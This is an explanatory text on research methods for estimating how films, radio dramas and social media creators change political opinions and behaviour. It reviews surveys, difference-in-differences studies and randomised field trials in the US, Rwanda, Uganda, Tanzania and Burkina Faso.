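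The surveys of this film give little support to the claim that frightening films make people give up. They give more support to the claim that impossible science weakens belief, though the German viewers who became less certain were no less willing to act.

### *Don't Look Up* and absorbed viewers

*Don't Look Up*, a satire released on Netflix in December 2021, uses a comet to represent climate change. Two astronomers warn that the comet will destroy the Earth, and politicians and television presenters ignore them. Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* studies the film in two ways, using a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people conducted in April and May 2022.

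One approach was to compare viewers with non-viewers on concern about climate change, motivation to act and support for policy. This is the comparison that bears on the effect of viewing, but it is open to selection bias because a survey taken months after the release could not measure how concerned people had been beforehand.

The other was to compare viewers with each other. Among both Democrats and Republicans, those who were more absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. Merry and Payne conclude that absorption in entertainment can shape opinion on policy. But this comparison leaves out non-viewers, and the result could appear even if the film had changed nobody's mind.

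Suppose that half of the viewers already supported strong climate policy before seeing the film. A satire about people who ignore scientists is more enjoyable for someone who shares its anger, so suppose also that 70% of these supporters became absorbed in it, compared with 30% of everyone else. Strong policy would then have the support of 70% of absorbed viewers and 30% of the rest, so the film would appear to have a 40-point effect even though it persuaded no one. Finding the same pattern within each party rules out the explanation that Democrats were more absorbed than Republicans, but prior concern could still explain it, because Republicans also differ among themselves about the climate.

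Even if absorption persuaded people, the association would not measure the film's average effect, since viewers who found it smug may have turned against its message. Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report a national survey with over 2,700 responses in which the film's effect differed by party. Among viewers, support for immediate government action on climate rose by 1% for Democrats and 9% for independents but fell by 15% for Republicans.

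This result is compatible with Merry and Payne's. Republicans who were absorbed in the film could support climate policy more than those who were bored, even if Republican viewers as a whole support it less than they would have without the film. If the drop among Republicans is real, it is a more serious kind of backfire than anything the researchers found with *The Day After Tomorrow*. An average over all viewers would hide it, because the three changes would nearly cancel out if the groups were the same size. The drop needs confirming in a study that randomly assigns Republicans to watch the film, because those who chose to watch such a satire are unlikely to be typical.

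### Carbon offsets after *An Inconvenient Truth*

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) examined what people bought rather than what viewers said about their own opinions. Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* opened across the United States in June 2006 and urged its audience to act against climate change. One way to act was to buy a carbon offset, a payment to a project that reduces emissions, such as a wind farm or a new forest. Jacobsen obtained the date and buyer's postcode for 12,902 offsets sold by the charity Carbonfund between March 2006 and March 2008, as well as a list of the 1,389 postcodes where cinemas showed the film.

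He then used difference-in-differences to compare postcodes within 10 miles of a showing with those farther away. In June and July 2006, when the film made most of its money, purchases rose by about 50% in the nearby postcodes relative to the others. Estimates from different statistical models ranged from 45% to 63%. The increase was largest within five miles and shrank with distance up to about 15 miles, as one would expect if a long drive kept people from going.

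There was weak evidence of a smaller effect in August and September, and by October the effect was close to zero. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered a year, so people who had acquired the habit should have bought again in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise in purchases. Carbonfund sent no specific reminder that a year had passed, so some people may have forgotten.

Purchase records avoid several of the problems with surveys. They don't depend on people remembering whether they saw the film or answering an interviewer honestly. Buying a carbon offset, which cost about $100 on average, is also better evidence of commitment than reporting that one is "very concerned", because people often don't act on their stated intentions. Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, describes surveys in which people who had seen *An Inconvenient Truth* were more willing to cut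 their emissions, but a follow-up a month later found little change in behaviour.

The main threat to Jacobsen's result is that the cinemas showing the film tended to be in more liberal areas, where other news that June might have prompted people to buy offsets. The two groups of postcodes followed similar trends outside the release period, which makes this less likely, although the records include only three months before the film opened. When Jacobsen allowed areas with different populations to respond differently in June and July, the estimate fell only to about 40%. He also found no sign that the effect was confined to liberal areas.

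Gore's television interviews may also have led people who lived 50 miles from a showing to buy offsets, and the subtraction would remove those purchases. The 50% therefore measures the added effect of a nearby showing, not the full effect of the film's release.

In absolute terms the rise was small: about 182 extra offsets, worth $16,150. Jacobsen estimates that if every other seller had the same increase, the film prevented emissions equal to a year's worth from 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households. He chose offsets partly because an effect on them would be easy to detect. Few people bought them, and those who did were presumably worried about the climate, so a few extra buyers made a large percentage difference.

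The film's effect on most other behaviour would have been too diluted to detect. Jacobsen gives the example of household electricity. If 2% of people in an area saw the film and each cut their use by 10%, the area's use would fall by 0.2%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Similarly, if only those 2% responded by buying offsets, they would have had to buy them at 26 times the usual rate to raise total purchases by half. That is possible for something so rare, particularly if many viewers were already about to buy one, but nobody should expect a 50% change in anything more common.

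The share of people who saw a film also limits how much watching it could have changed national opinion. Jacobsen cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the Earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, and he thinks it plausible that the film caused some of this. If only 2% of Americans had seen it, persuading every viewer would have raised the figure by at most 2 points. The rest of the rise would have to come from publicity, other events or chance. Gallup's figures on a similar question rose only from 58% in March 2006 to 61% a year later.

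### From concern to policy

Greater concern about warming does not necessarily increase support for a law, and a law with wide support may still not pass. In PIPA's June 2004 poll, 81% of respondents already supported the targets of the McCain-Lieberman bill to limit emissions, and 67% still did when told that it might cost a household $15 a month. Yet only 31% thought global warming was pressing enough to justify costly steps immediately, and Congress never passed the bill. Raising support by another point would have made little difference, but a film that led voters to give the issue higher priority might have mattered more. Leiserowitz found that many Americans were concerned about warming but fewer actively worried about it, which he thought helped to explain why they gave it a low priority.

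Voters also need to know that their representatives disagree with them. In the same poll, 58% assumed their member of Congress would vote for the Kyoto treaty on emissions, and PIPA thought people overestimated support for it among politicians. Someone who leaves the cinema alarmed but believes her representative already agrees with her has little reason to write to him.

The German study comes closest to measuring demand for policy. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, viewers assigned governments and business even more of the responsibility for protecting the climate, compared with individual citizens. But they also rated Germany's existing climate policy more highly, perhaps because the American government in the film behaves so badly. Most still wanted their government to do more. It is unclear whether they would have put more pressure on it, since people who want action but think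 their government is already doing fairly well may not press it very hard.

None of these studies followed legislators, so they can't show whether a film influenced a legislator's decision directly. They also would not detect a film's effect on its opponents. Waxman reported in May 2004, more than two weeks before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, that a coalition including the National Association of Manufacturers was lobbying in Washington to stop the film from helping the emissions bill. If that lobbying changed any votes, the film made the bill less likely to pass, even if everyone who saw the film supported the bill afterwards.

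## Experiments that assign people to watch

The surveys of climate films could not rule out that viewers thought differently from everyone else before they bought their tickets. Researchers can remove this selection bias by deciding at random who watches. If a coin toss decides, people who already worry about nuclear war are equally likely to end up in either group, as are people with any other trait, measured or not. The average of Y(0), the answer people would give without seeing the film, is then the same in both groups apart from chance. Chance differences shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate their likely size.

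Random assignment prevents selection bias only if researchers compare everyone they assigned, including people who never watched. Suppose they invite 1,000 people to a free screening of a film about arms control and don't invite another 1,000. Of the invited group, 600 go, and 100 of the others see the film anyway. Later, 56% of the invited group and 53% of the other group support a treaty. The 3-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered the film. Comparing the 600 who went with the 400 who stayed at home would reintroduce selection bias, because those 600 chose to go.

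The invitation raised the share who watched from 10% to 60%. If it changed opinions only by getting people to watch, and discouraged nobody from watching, then the whole 3-point difference comes from the additional 50% who watched, and the film moved their opinions by 6 points on average. Something that affects the outcome only by changing exposure to the film is called an instrument. The 6-point estimate describes people who watch only if invited, so it may not apply to everyone else.

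Some experiments use forced viewing, in which participants watch the film they are given, even if they would never have chosen it. Others use encouragement, where researchers invite or pay people to watch in their own time, often over several weeks. Encouragement is more realistic, but some people ignore it, which makes the measured effect smaller.

### Films about healthcare and prison

Before 2011, political scientists had rarely tested films that people watch purely for entertainment. In *Moving Pictures?*, Adkins and Castle cite one exception, a study by Mulligan and Habel (2011). It found that *The Cider House Rules*, a 1999 drama about a doctor who performs illegal abortions, clearly moved viewers' attitudes in a pro-choice direction.

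Adkins and Castle ran an experiment in early 2011, when American courts were hearing challenges to President Obama's health reform. They told 268 students that the study was about film ratings, and hid four questions on health policy in a long survey. About two weeks later, each student watched one of three films. In *The Rainmaker*, an insurer refuses to pay for a leukaemia patient's bone marrow transplant. *As Good as It Gets* is a romantic comedy in which a writer arranges treatment for a waitress's son. The control film, *That Thing You Do!*, is about a rock band in 1964.

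The students answered the health questions again straight after the film, and all but 16 did so once more two weeks later. The table shows how much more their support rose than the control group's, on a five-point scale. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Proposal | *The Rainmaker*, same night | Two weeks later | *As Good as It Gets*, same night | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
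| Government-run healthcare | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Medicare for the uninsured | 0.16 | 0.30* | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Optional government insurance | 0.24* | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.29* |
| New agency to oversee insurers | 0.43* | 0.34* | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Five of the 16 results are significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The most convincing is the effect of *The Rainmaker* on support for a new agency, which was still about four fifths of its original size after two weeks. Adkins and Castle had predicted this because the media had discussed that proposal the least and people's views on it were less settled. But the proposal also best fits a film about a crooked insurer, so the experiment can't show whether the film worked because the idea was unfamiliar or because it was relevant to the plot.

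They also found no sign that the effects depended on viewers' party, and argued that people are less guarded when they expect entertainment. The experiment was too small to support that argument, because on the new agency, the margin of error for the difference in effect between Democrats and independents was about 0.7 points, larger than the effect.

*Just Mercy* (2019) tells the true story of Walter McMillian, a Black man from Alabama who spent six years on death row for a murder he did not commit. *Film intervention increases empathic understanding of formerly incarcerated people* (Reddan, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) assigned 749 Americans, recruited to resemble the national population, to watch either this film or one of two other docudramas about underdogs. They watched at home and answered 20 questions on criminal justice before and after the film. The researchers combined the answers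 into an index from 0 to 100.

Afterwards, people who had seen *Just Mercy* scored about 4 points (0.25 standard deviations) higher on support for reform than the control group. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and an effect of 0.25 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Support for the death penalty fell by 0.34 standard deviations. Conservatives and liberals both became more supportive of reform.

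The researchers also showed participants videos of men who had been in prison and asked them to judge what the men were feeling. *Just Mercy* made people better at this but did not make them report more compassion for the men.

The study measured one behaviour, whether participants signed a petition that Stanford University (2024) describes as supporting a federal law to restore voting rights to people with a criminal record. According to DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024), people who had seen *Just Mercy* were 7.7% more likely to sign than the control group. Signing a petition in an online study takes little effort. But the petition was about voting, not wrongful convictions or the death penalty, so the film seems to have affected views beyond the issues in its plot.

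The 749 participants include only people who confirmed that they had paid attention to their film, so these figures are not strictly intention-to-treat effects. If some people switched off *Just Mercy* because they disliked its message, those who remained would be easier to persuade than the control group. Measuring attitudes beforehand corrects for differences in starting opinions, but not in how open people are to the film.

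Published experiments may also overstate how persuasive films are. Adkins and Castle knew of only one modern study of a film that had found none of the effects its researchers expected. Films may be that persuasive, but researchers who find no effect may also be less likely to publish. Reddan and colleagues registered their main predictions and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the successes.

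### Police dramas

*Just Mercy* criticises the justice system, but American police dramas mostly present officers as heroes. *Copaganda* (Reny, Kim and Fernandez, 2025) confirmed this from the scripts of top-rated shows, and found in four national surveys that people who watched more of them thought better of the police. Selection bias could explain this, because people who admire the police may enjoy these shows more. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, in which the dramas increased trust in the police across racial groups, even among people whose own encounters with officers contradicted what they saw on screen.

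Kim (2024) described one of these experiments as "preference-incorporating", meaning that researchers find out what people would choose to watch as well as assigning programmes at random. They can then estimate the effect separately for likely viewers and for everyone else. Kim reported a stronger effect among people more likely to choose police dramas, while *Copaganda* reports effects regardless of people's preferences. Both can be true if the shows raise trust in both groups, but more among fans. An average over everyone would then understate the effect on the shows' actual audience.

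*Asymmetry in media effects on perceptions of police* reports an experiment with positive, negative and mixed clips from entertainment media. Negative images of the police had the clearest effect. This may be because most Americans have already seen hundreds of heroic officers on television, so one more changes little. An experiment with a single clip cannot measure the effect of years of viewing, because the control group has also watched these shows for years.

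### Paying people to follow social media creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied repeated exposure in people's ordinary feeds. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, during the presidential election and its aftermath, they encouraged some participants to follow five creators who were new to them.

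One group received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly covered politics. A second group's recommended creators mostly covered subjects such as food and fashion, but a programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to make occasional educational videos on policy. A placebo group's recommended creators avoided politics. Two more groups received no recommendations. Of these, one got texts and emails summarising the Initiative's messages, and the other got nothing.

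Recommending creators had only a modest effect on what people watched, and so did paying people $1 for each creator they followed. The researchers therefore focused on people who could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The quizzes asked about non-political details to avoid teaching people politics. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator during the study. The videos typically lasted a minute or a minute and a half, so total viewing time was roughly the length of a feature film.

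In January 2025, people assigned to political creators were about 0.10 standard deviations more liberal on an overall index of political positions than people who had received nothing. People assigned to mostly apolitical creators were 0.08 standard deviations more liberal, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups gave about 10 percentage points more to liberal causes, relative to conservative ones, when the researchers asked them to choose. Those assigned to political creators were also about 3 percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, than people who had received nothing, and about 6 points more likely than the placebo group. There was no similar effect on votes for the House or Senate, and neither group became more likely to vote or protest.

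The placebo group also became more conservative before the election, by 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers think this happened because the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media while right-leaning content was doing well there. This shift accounts for about half of the 0.15 gap between the political and placebo groups just before the election. Because the quizzes could also change opinions through everything else people saw, they are not a valid instrument for the effect of the assigned creators. The researchers report intention-to-treat effects instead.

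Because the researchers tested many outcomes, they corrected for 94 comparisons. After this correction, the most robust findings were the effect on donations and a large increase in political knowledge, while up to 30% of the apparent effects on policy and party attitudes could be false positives. Managers of the Better Internet Initiative helped design the study and interpret the results, but only the academics had access to the data.

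Chmel and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on cable news and advertising:

| What people saw | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| About 60 short videos from progressive creators over five months | About 0.1 standard deviations |
| CNN instead of Fox News, almost six hours a week for four weeks | About 0.05 to 0.07 |
| 21 more Democratic than Republican television adverts | 0.02, or 0.3 points of vote share |
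| About 140 Facebook and Instagram adverts, mostly from the viewer's own side | Close to zero |

The comparison with Broockman and Kalla's cable news experiment is uncertain because the difference between 0.07 and 0.10 is well within the margin of error. Spenkuch and Toniatti's advertising figure is for votes, which are probably harder to change than survey answers. Also, 21 adverts of 30 seconds each last about ten minutes, so the creators were not obviously more persuasive per minute. A safer conclusion is that an hour or so of short videos, spread over months, can have at least a small effect on political views, even during a presidential campaign.

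### From participants to a real audience

Psychologists and political scientists often experiment on students, who may not react like other people. Adkins and Castle reply that results from students have often held up in other groups. They add that 54% of their students were Republicans or leaned Republican, which should have made them harder to persuade on health reform. The *Just Mercy* and creators experiments are a better answer because they found effects in much broader samples, though those effects were smaller than the largest one among the students.

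Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Adkins and Castle used a cover story about film ratings to try to prevent this. Reddan and colleagues used no cover story. They asked people about prisons, showed them a film about a wrongful conviction and then asked about prisons again. Participants trying to please them would probably have reported more compassion too, so the lack of any increase is mildly reassuring, although compassion was already high. In the creators experiment, people assigned to mostly apolitical creators didn't notice their feeds becoming more liberal, so they had less reason to guess the purpose. The researchers also note that participants did not exaggerate how often they voted or protested.

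Captive audiences are a bigger problem for predicting a film's effect after its release. Suppose a film about prisons raises support for reform by 2 points among the tenth of the population who would buy a ticket, and by 8 points among everyone else. An experiment that showed it to everyone would find an average effect of 7.4 points, but the effect on its cinema audience would be only 2 points.

Something similar may apply to progressive creators, who seemed to have less effect on Democrats, the people most likely to follow them anyway. But Chmel and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate creators' influence, because people trust a creator they chose more than one they were paid to follow. Recruiting participants from creators' existing audiences, as they suggest, would help settle the question.

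Little is known about how long the effects last. Adkins and Castle stopped measuring after two weeks. Reddan told DW that preliminary evidence from a follow-up study shows some effects of *Just Mercy* lasting at least three months. A series or a creator can also renew its effect if people keep watching. People in the creators experiment still watched several of their assigned creators' videos a week after the quizzes ended, whereas most of the Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN soon returned to their old habits.

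All of these experiments measure viewing effects, not release effects. *The Rainmaker* was more than 13 years old when the students saw it, so they watched it without the reviews, interviews and attacks that surround a new film. Trials that assign whole communities can capture some of the release effect.

### Why one film can't show what persuades

Even a perfect experiment with *Just Mercy* would show only that it worked better than the comparison films. It differs from them in its story, actors, music, villain and message, and any of these could matter. Recruiting more viewers would make the estimate more precise but would not show which features caused the effect. Likewise, *The Rainmaker* had more effect than *As Good as It Gets*, but that does not prove that explicit messages persuade better than subtle ones, because the comparison included only one film of each kind.

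Using many videos reduces the risk that a result depends on one unusual example. But randomly assigning videos does not randomise the features inside them, as *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) explains. If campaign adverts tend to show the candidate in cheerful scenes, viewers may prefer those adverts because of the scenes, not the candidate.

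Nakamura and colleagues tested this problem using 10,000 levels of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, played by a computer program. Princess Peach tended to appear where there were pipes, which are obstacles. The program ignored her, so her true effect on how often Mario jumped was zero. Simple comparisons still suggested that she made him jump more. Adjusting for the number of pipes removed only part of the error, because their position and timing mattered too.

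To solve this, the researchers have a generative AI model reconstruct each video and use the model's internal representation as a compact description of everything else on screen. A second neural network extracts the parts needed to compare similar moments with and without the feature. In the Mario test, the method correctly gave an effect of zero. The researchers then applied it to 849 television adverts from the 2020 presidential campaign, which 1,108 people rated second by second, and found that showing the candidate more raised the ratings.

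The method can use existing videos, but it needs many of them. The adverts averaged 37 seconds, and the method would be much harder to use on feature films, where a scene may matter because of something that happened an hour earlier. A rating during an advert is also different from an opinion about policy weeks later.

A more direct approach is to compare several versions of the same story. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) did this in an experiment on foreign policy, using an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text alone and a short summary. The video changed policy preferences no more than the long text alone did, and slightly less than the text with images. All three had more effect than the short summary. This suggests that the detail in a story can matter more than whether people watch or read it, though an AI-generated video made for a survey may lack much of what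 makes a good film absorbing.

The creators experiment included a similar comparison, because the texts and emails covered the same issues as the Initiative's videos. By January, people assigned to the mostly apolitical creators were 0.065 standard deviations more liberal than people who got the messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 0.083 for the political creators, but their videos were much more partisan than the messages, so either the content or the creators could explain it.

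## Field trials of entertainment-education dramas

The experiments with *The Rainmaker* and *Just Mercy* tested commercial films on individual viewers. Governments and charities also fund entertainment-education, which is drama meant both to entertain and to change a chosen belief, norm or behaviour. Much of it is radio and television serials in poorer countries. Researchers have tested several of these serials by randomly choosing which villages or broadcast areas receive them. People who follow the story can then discuss it with neighbours who missed it, and any effect of those conversations is part of the release effect.

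### The Sabido method

The best-known way of writing these dramas comes from Miguel Sabido, a Mexican theatre director. Hollywood, Health & Society's *A Conversation* credits him with seven entertainment-education telenovelas for the network Televisa between 1975 and 1982. His serials rely on three types of character: positive characters who live by the values the drama promotes, negative characters who reject them, and transitional characters who waver before they change. The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* stresses that the audience must see characters rewarded or punished for what they do. In a serial about family planning, for example, a young husband might hesitate between imitating a contented friend who has two children and a boastful friend who has nine and cannot feed them.

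The makers study their audience before they write. According to The Compass for SBC's *Theoretical Framework Sabido Methodology*, they use this research to find local versions of the characters and to draw up a grid of the values each will represent.

Sabido's idea that viewers learn from characters came from the psychologist Albert Bandura. In Bandura's experiments, children who watched an adult attack an inflatable doll tended to copy the attack, whether they saw it in person or on film. Sabido showed Bandura episodes of *Ven Conmigo*, a telenovela about adult literacy. *The theory heard around the world* describes Bandura's surprise at seeing his theory turned into popular television. It also reports that 25,000 people came to collect free literacy booklets the day after an episode mentioned the distribution centre. As with Holland's light switch, it is hard to think of anything else that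 would have brought so many people there that day, but collecting a booklet is much easier than learning to read.

*From Watching to Calling* uses timing more systematically. The Mexican telenovela *Vencer el Miedo*, which ran from January to March 2020, promoted a telephone hotline on sexual health. Researchers analysed 11,878 calls to see how the number and type of callers changed after key moments in the plot. The pattern supported the idea that transitional characters matter most, especially when they resemble the audience. This design, called an interrupted time series, compares what happens after an event with the earlier trend. It suits quick responses such as phone calls, but over months or years too many other things can change the trend.

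### A single comparison region in Tanzania

From 1993, Radio Tanzania broadcast *Twende na Wakati*, a soap opera that promoted family planning and HIV prevention. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, reports that the makers had the station wait until 1995 to air it in the Dodoma area, so that Dodoma could serve as a comparison. They chose Dodoma because it was the only area where the transmitter carried its own programmes for part of the day, so the choice was not random.

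According to the Communication Initiative's *Impact Data*, the share of sexually active men who reported using family planning rose from 14% to 21% between 1993 and 1995 where the drama aired, and fell from 29% to 19% in Dodoma. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 17 percentage points. But 10 of those points come from the fall in Dodoma, and they belong in the estimate only if use would also have fallen by 10 points where the drama aired, had it not been broadcast. If use would have stayed at 14% there, the effect was 7 points.

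The fall in Dodoma might have occurred because clinics ran short of supplies or because a different mix of men answered the second survey. Interviewing more men there would have measured the fall more precisely but would not have explained it. The figures also depend on what men told interviewers, and the evaluation warned that the men might overstate the drama's influence.

Clinic records are more convincing. In the first six months of broadcasts, new family planning users at clinics in the treatment area rose from 30 to 45 a month. The Communication Initiative also describes records from after 1995, which suggest that adoption increased in Dodoma once the drama aired there. Any other explanation would have to account for a rise in both places shortly after the broadcasts began. But these are only two regions, and a trial with many would make it much easier to rule out coincidence.

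### Why the number of communities matters

People in the same village use the same clinic and roads and hear the same rumours, so their answers tend to be similar. A tenth interview in one village therefore adds less information than a first interview in another. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people interviewed in each cluster (here, a village) and r is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the number of independently sampled people who would provide the same precision.

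Suppose that r is 0.05, half of the clusters hear a drama, and about half of the people support some proposal:

| Clusters and interviews | Total interviews | Design effect | Equivalent unrelated people | Margin of error for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 villages, 40 people each | 480 | 2.95 | 163 | 15 points |
| 12 villages, 400 people each | 4,800 | 20.95 | 229 | 13 points |
| 120 villages, 4 people each | 480 | 1.15 | 417 | 10 points |

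Conducting ten times as many interviews in the same 12 villages would barely improve the estimate. Even interviewing everyone there would provide no more information than interviewing 240 unrelated people (12 divided by r). Spreading the original 480 interviews over 120 villages would improve the estimate more, although reaching them would cost more. With only one region in each group, as in the Tanzanian study, researchers can't estimate how much regions differ by chance, so they can't calculate a reliable margin of error.

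### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

Radio helped to incite the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed three quarters of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later the organisation LaBenevolencija made *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), a radio soap opera about two fictional communities that fight after a land shortage. The communities represent Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers could not name because of censorship. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace.

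Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the drama in 12 communities, with 40 adults in each. She paired similar communities and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each group, played four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo and served drinks. Both groups had the same visits and company, so only the programme's content differed. *New Dawn* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the *Urunana* groups to avoid it for the year and promised them a stereo and the tapes afterwards.

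At the end of the year she asked whether people agreed with a series of statements. She classed some as personal beliefs and others as perceptions of social norms:

| Statement | Paluck's category | Effect of *New Dawn* on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | No clear change |
| People who stand by share responsibility for evil | Belief | No clear change |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No clear change |
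| Recovery from trauma is possible | Belief | Lower |
| I tell my children to marry within our group | Norm | Lower |
| People who disagree should keep quiet | Norm | Lower |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | Lower |
| I should never talk about painful experiences | Norm | Lower |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No clear change |

The effect on marriage advice was fairly large. A person with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance after listening to *New Dawn*. Yet listeners were no more likely to believe that mixed marriages help bring peace. Paluck concluded that the drama changed perceived norms without changing beliefs. She suggested that people resisted its lessons about violence because they had lived through so much of it. Many said the genocide had come as a surprise, contrary to what the programme taught about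 warning signs.

This conclusion depends partly on how she sorted the statements. "It is naive to trust" could easily count as a personal belief. The statement most plainly about other people, on mistrust in the community, showed no clear change. So the trial gives good evidence that the drama changed what people thought they should do, but less evidence that it changed what they thought their neighbours did.

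Paluck also watched how people behaved when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, each group received a stereo and had to decide who would look after it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving it to the local authority and the others agreed. The *New Dawn* groups argued more. Across their six discussions, members raised seven objections to the opening proposal and made seven comments about the group's ability to cooperate, compared with one of each in the six health groups.

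Of everything the trial measured, these discussions came closest to political behaviour, and they are more persuasive than interview answers because people had something to gain. But only 12 discussions took place. On each measure, four of the six pairs differed, and all four differences favoured *New Dawn*. Paluck reports the results on both measures as significant, but four differences would all point the same way by chance one time in eight. The interview results are more precise because answers within communities were only weakly correlated.

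### Violence, HIV and forced marriage

A trial in Uganda found a similar split between personal attitudes and what people expect of others. In *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020) describe 670 film screenings in 112 villages, with more than 10,000 adults attending. During the intermission, audiences in randomly chosen villages saw short dramas about domestic violence, while audiences in the others saw dramas on unrelated topics. Interviewers returned two and eight months later for what appeared to be a separate survey. J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda* gives a sample of 5,534 people in 110 villages.

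The dramas had no significant effect on whether people thought a husband was ever justified in hitting his wife. But women became much more willing to report violence to local leaders, the police or their families. In the comparison villages, almost two thirds of women expected the community to punish them socially for reporting it, and the dramas reduced this belief by 18%. Men and women also became more likely to expect their neighbours to step in. Over six months, the share of households in which women experienced violence fell by an estimated 5 percentage points.

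This did not require attitudes to change, because most villagers already opposed severe violence. In the comparison villages, 86% said people should intervene if a man beat his wife every evening. The obstacle was that witnesses and victims expected others to doubt their motives. *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke 2020) reports evidence from a follow-up survey experiment that the dramas made women's allegations more credible.

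The evidence that violence fell comes from what people told interviewers. A drama that encourages women to speak up should, if anything, make them report more violence, which would hide a fall, so the result is easier to believe. But some women may have felt more ashamed to report violence after seeing it condemned.

In other trials, personal views and knowledge did change. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco tested *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV, with about 5,000 young adults in 80 urban areas of Nigeria. The comparison group watched a series with no health message. Among *Shuga* viewers, knowledge about HIV and attitudes to risky sex improved. Eight months later, they were about twice as likely as the comparison group to have had an HIV test, and sexually transmitted infections were less common among the women.

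The researchers also told some viewers what their peers thought, but this made no significant difference to the results. In this trial the drama seems to have worked mainly by changing individuals rather than by telling them about a norm. Green and colleagues cite another Nigerian study by the same team as evidence that such dramas can also change attitudes to domestic violence, at least in some groups.

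*A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Tanzanian villages to a two-hour radio drama about forced marriage or to a placebo. Researchers interviewed 1,200 randomly selected villagers and invited them to listen, and 83% came. Two weeks later, the drama had clearly reduced support for forced marriage, changed perceptions of the norm and made views on gender equality more liberal. After another 15 months the effects had shrunk, but some change in attitudes to forced marriage remained.

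Few trials of a single drama follow people for more than a year, and this one re-interviewed almost everyone. It shows that one evening's listening can still have an effect after that time, though the listeners were invited and the drama dealt with a practice relevant to their own lives.

Dramas can therefore change beliefs as well as norms. The Ugandan dramas removed a fear of speaking up, and *Shuga* taught viewers new facts about HIV. A drama's effect may depend on what stops its audience from acting, which would explain why a method that works in one place fails in another. The trials differ in too many other ways to test that idea.

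### Child survival in Burkina Faso

The two largest radio trials took place in Burkina Faso, where many community stations broadcast in local languages to areas that barely overlap, so researchers could assign stations at random while people listened at home as usual. The charity Development Media International (DMI) ran the campaigns in both trials, mixing short dramas with longer programmes and phone-ins.

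*Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) compared seven radio station areas that received a campaign from March 2012 to January 2015 with seven that did not. Stations in the campaign areas aired one-minute spots about ten times a day and two-hour programmes five days a week, covering 17 behaviours such as taking a feverish child to a clinic, breastfeeding and washing hands. To measure deaths, the researchers collected the pregnancy histories of 102,684 women.

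Deaths between the ages of one month and five years fell from 93 to 59 per 1,000 births in the comparison areas and from 125 to 85 in the campaign areas. After adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.22), so the best estimate is no effect, but the data are compatible with anything from an 18% reduction to a 22% increase. DMI had predicted a reduction of 16% to 23% by the third year. The trial did not support this prediction, but it could not rule out a reduction of 16% to 18%.

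The trial had only 14 clusters, and including more than 100,000 women could not make up for that. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of mortality between areas equal to 18% of the average, but it turned out to be 34%. That difference alone would require about three and a half times as many clusters.

With so few clusters, random assignment also left the groups badly matched. Families in the campaign areas lived a median of 6.3 kilometres from a health facility, against 2.5 kilometres in the comparison areas. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not be sure they had accounted for all of them. Mortality fell rapidly everywhere, perhaps because of new vaccines and free bed nets. One campaign station's signal also reached a comparison area.

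The campaign seems to have brought more children to clinics. An interrupted time-series analysis of clinic records estimated that it raised consultations for children under five by 35% in its first year, then by 20% and 16% in the next two. A simple comparison of the two groups of areas found no significant difference, so the evidence for these gains depends on the statistical model. If the gains were real, they could have saved lives without producing a detectable fall in deaths. Many of the extra visits may have been for minor illnesses, and clinics often gave poor care. In a 2011 evaluation, health workers checked only 28% of children for three important danger signs.

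### Contraception in Burkina Faso

The later trial gave a much clearer result. From 2016 to 2018, eight of 16 stations aired a family planning campaign, with ten 90-second spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026) studied 7,515 women. At the end of the campaign, 29.5% of women in the comparison areas were using modern contraception, and the share was 5.1 percentage points higher in the campaign areas. This difference is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes women who never listened.

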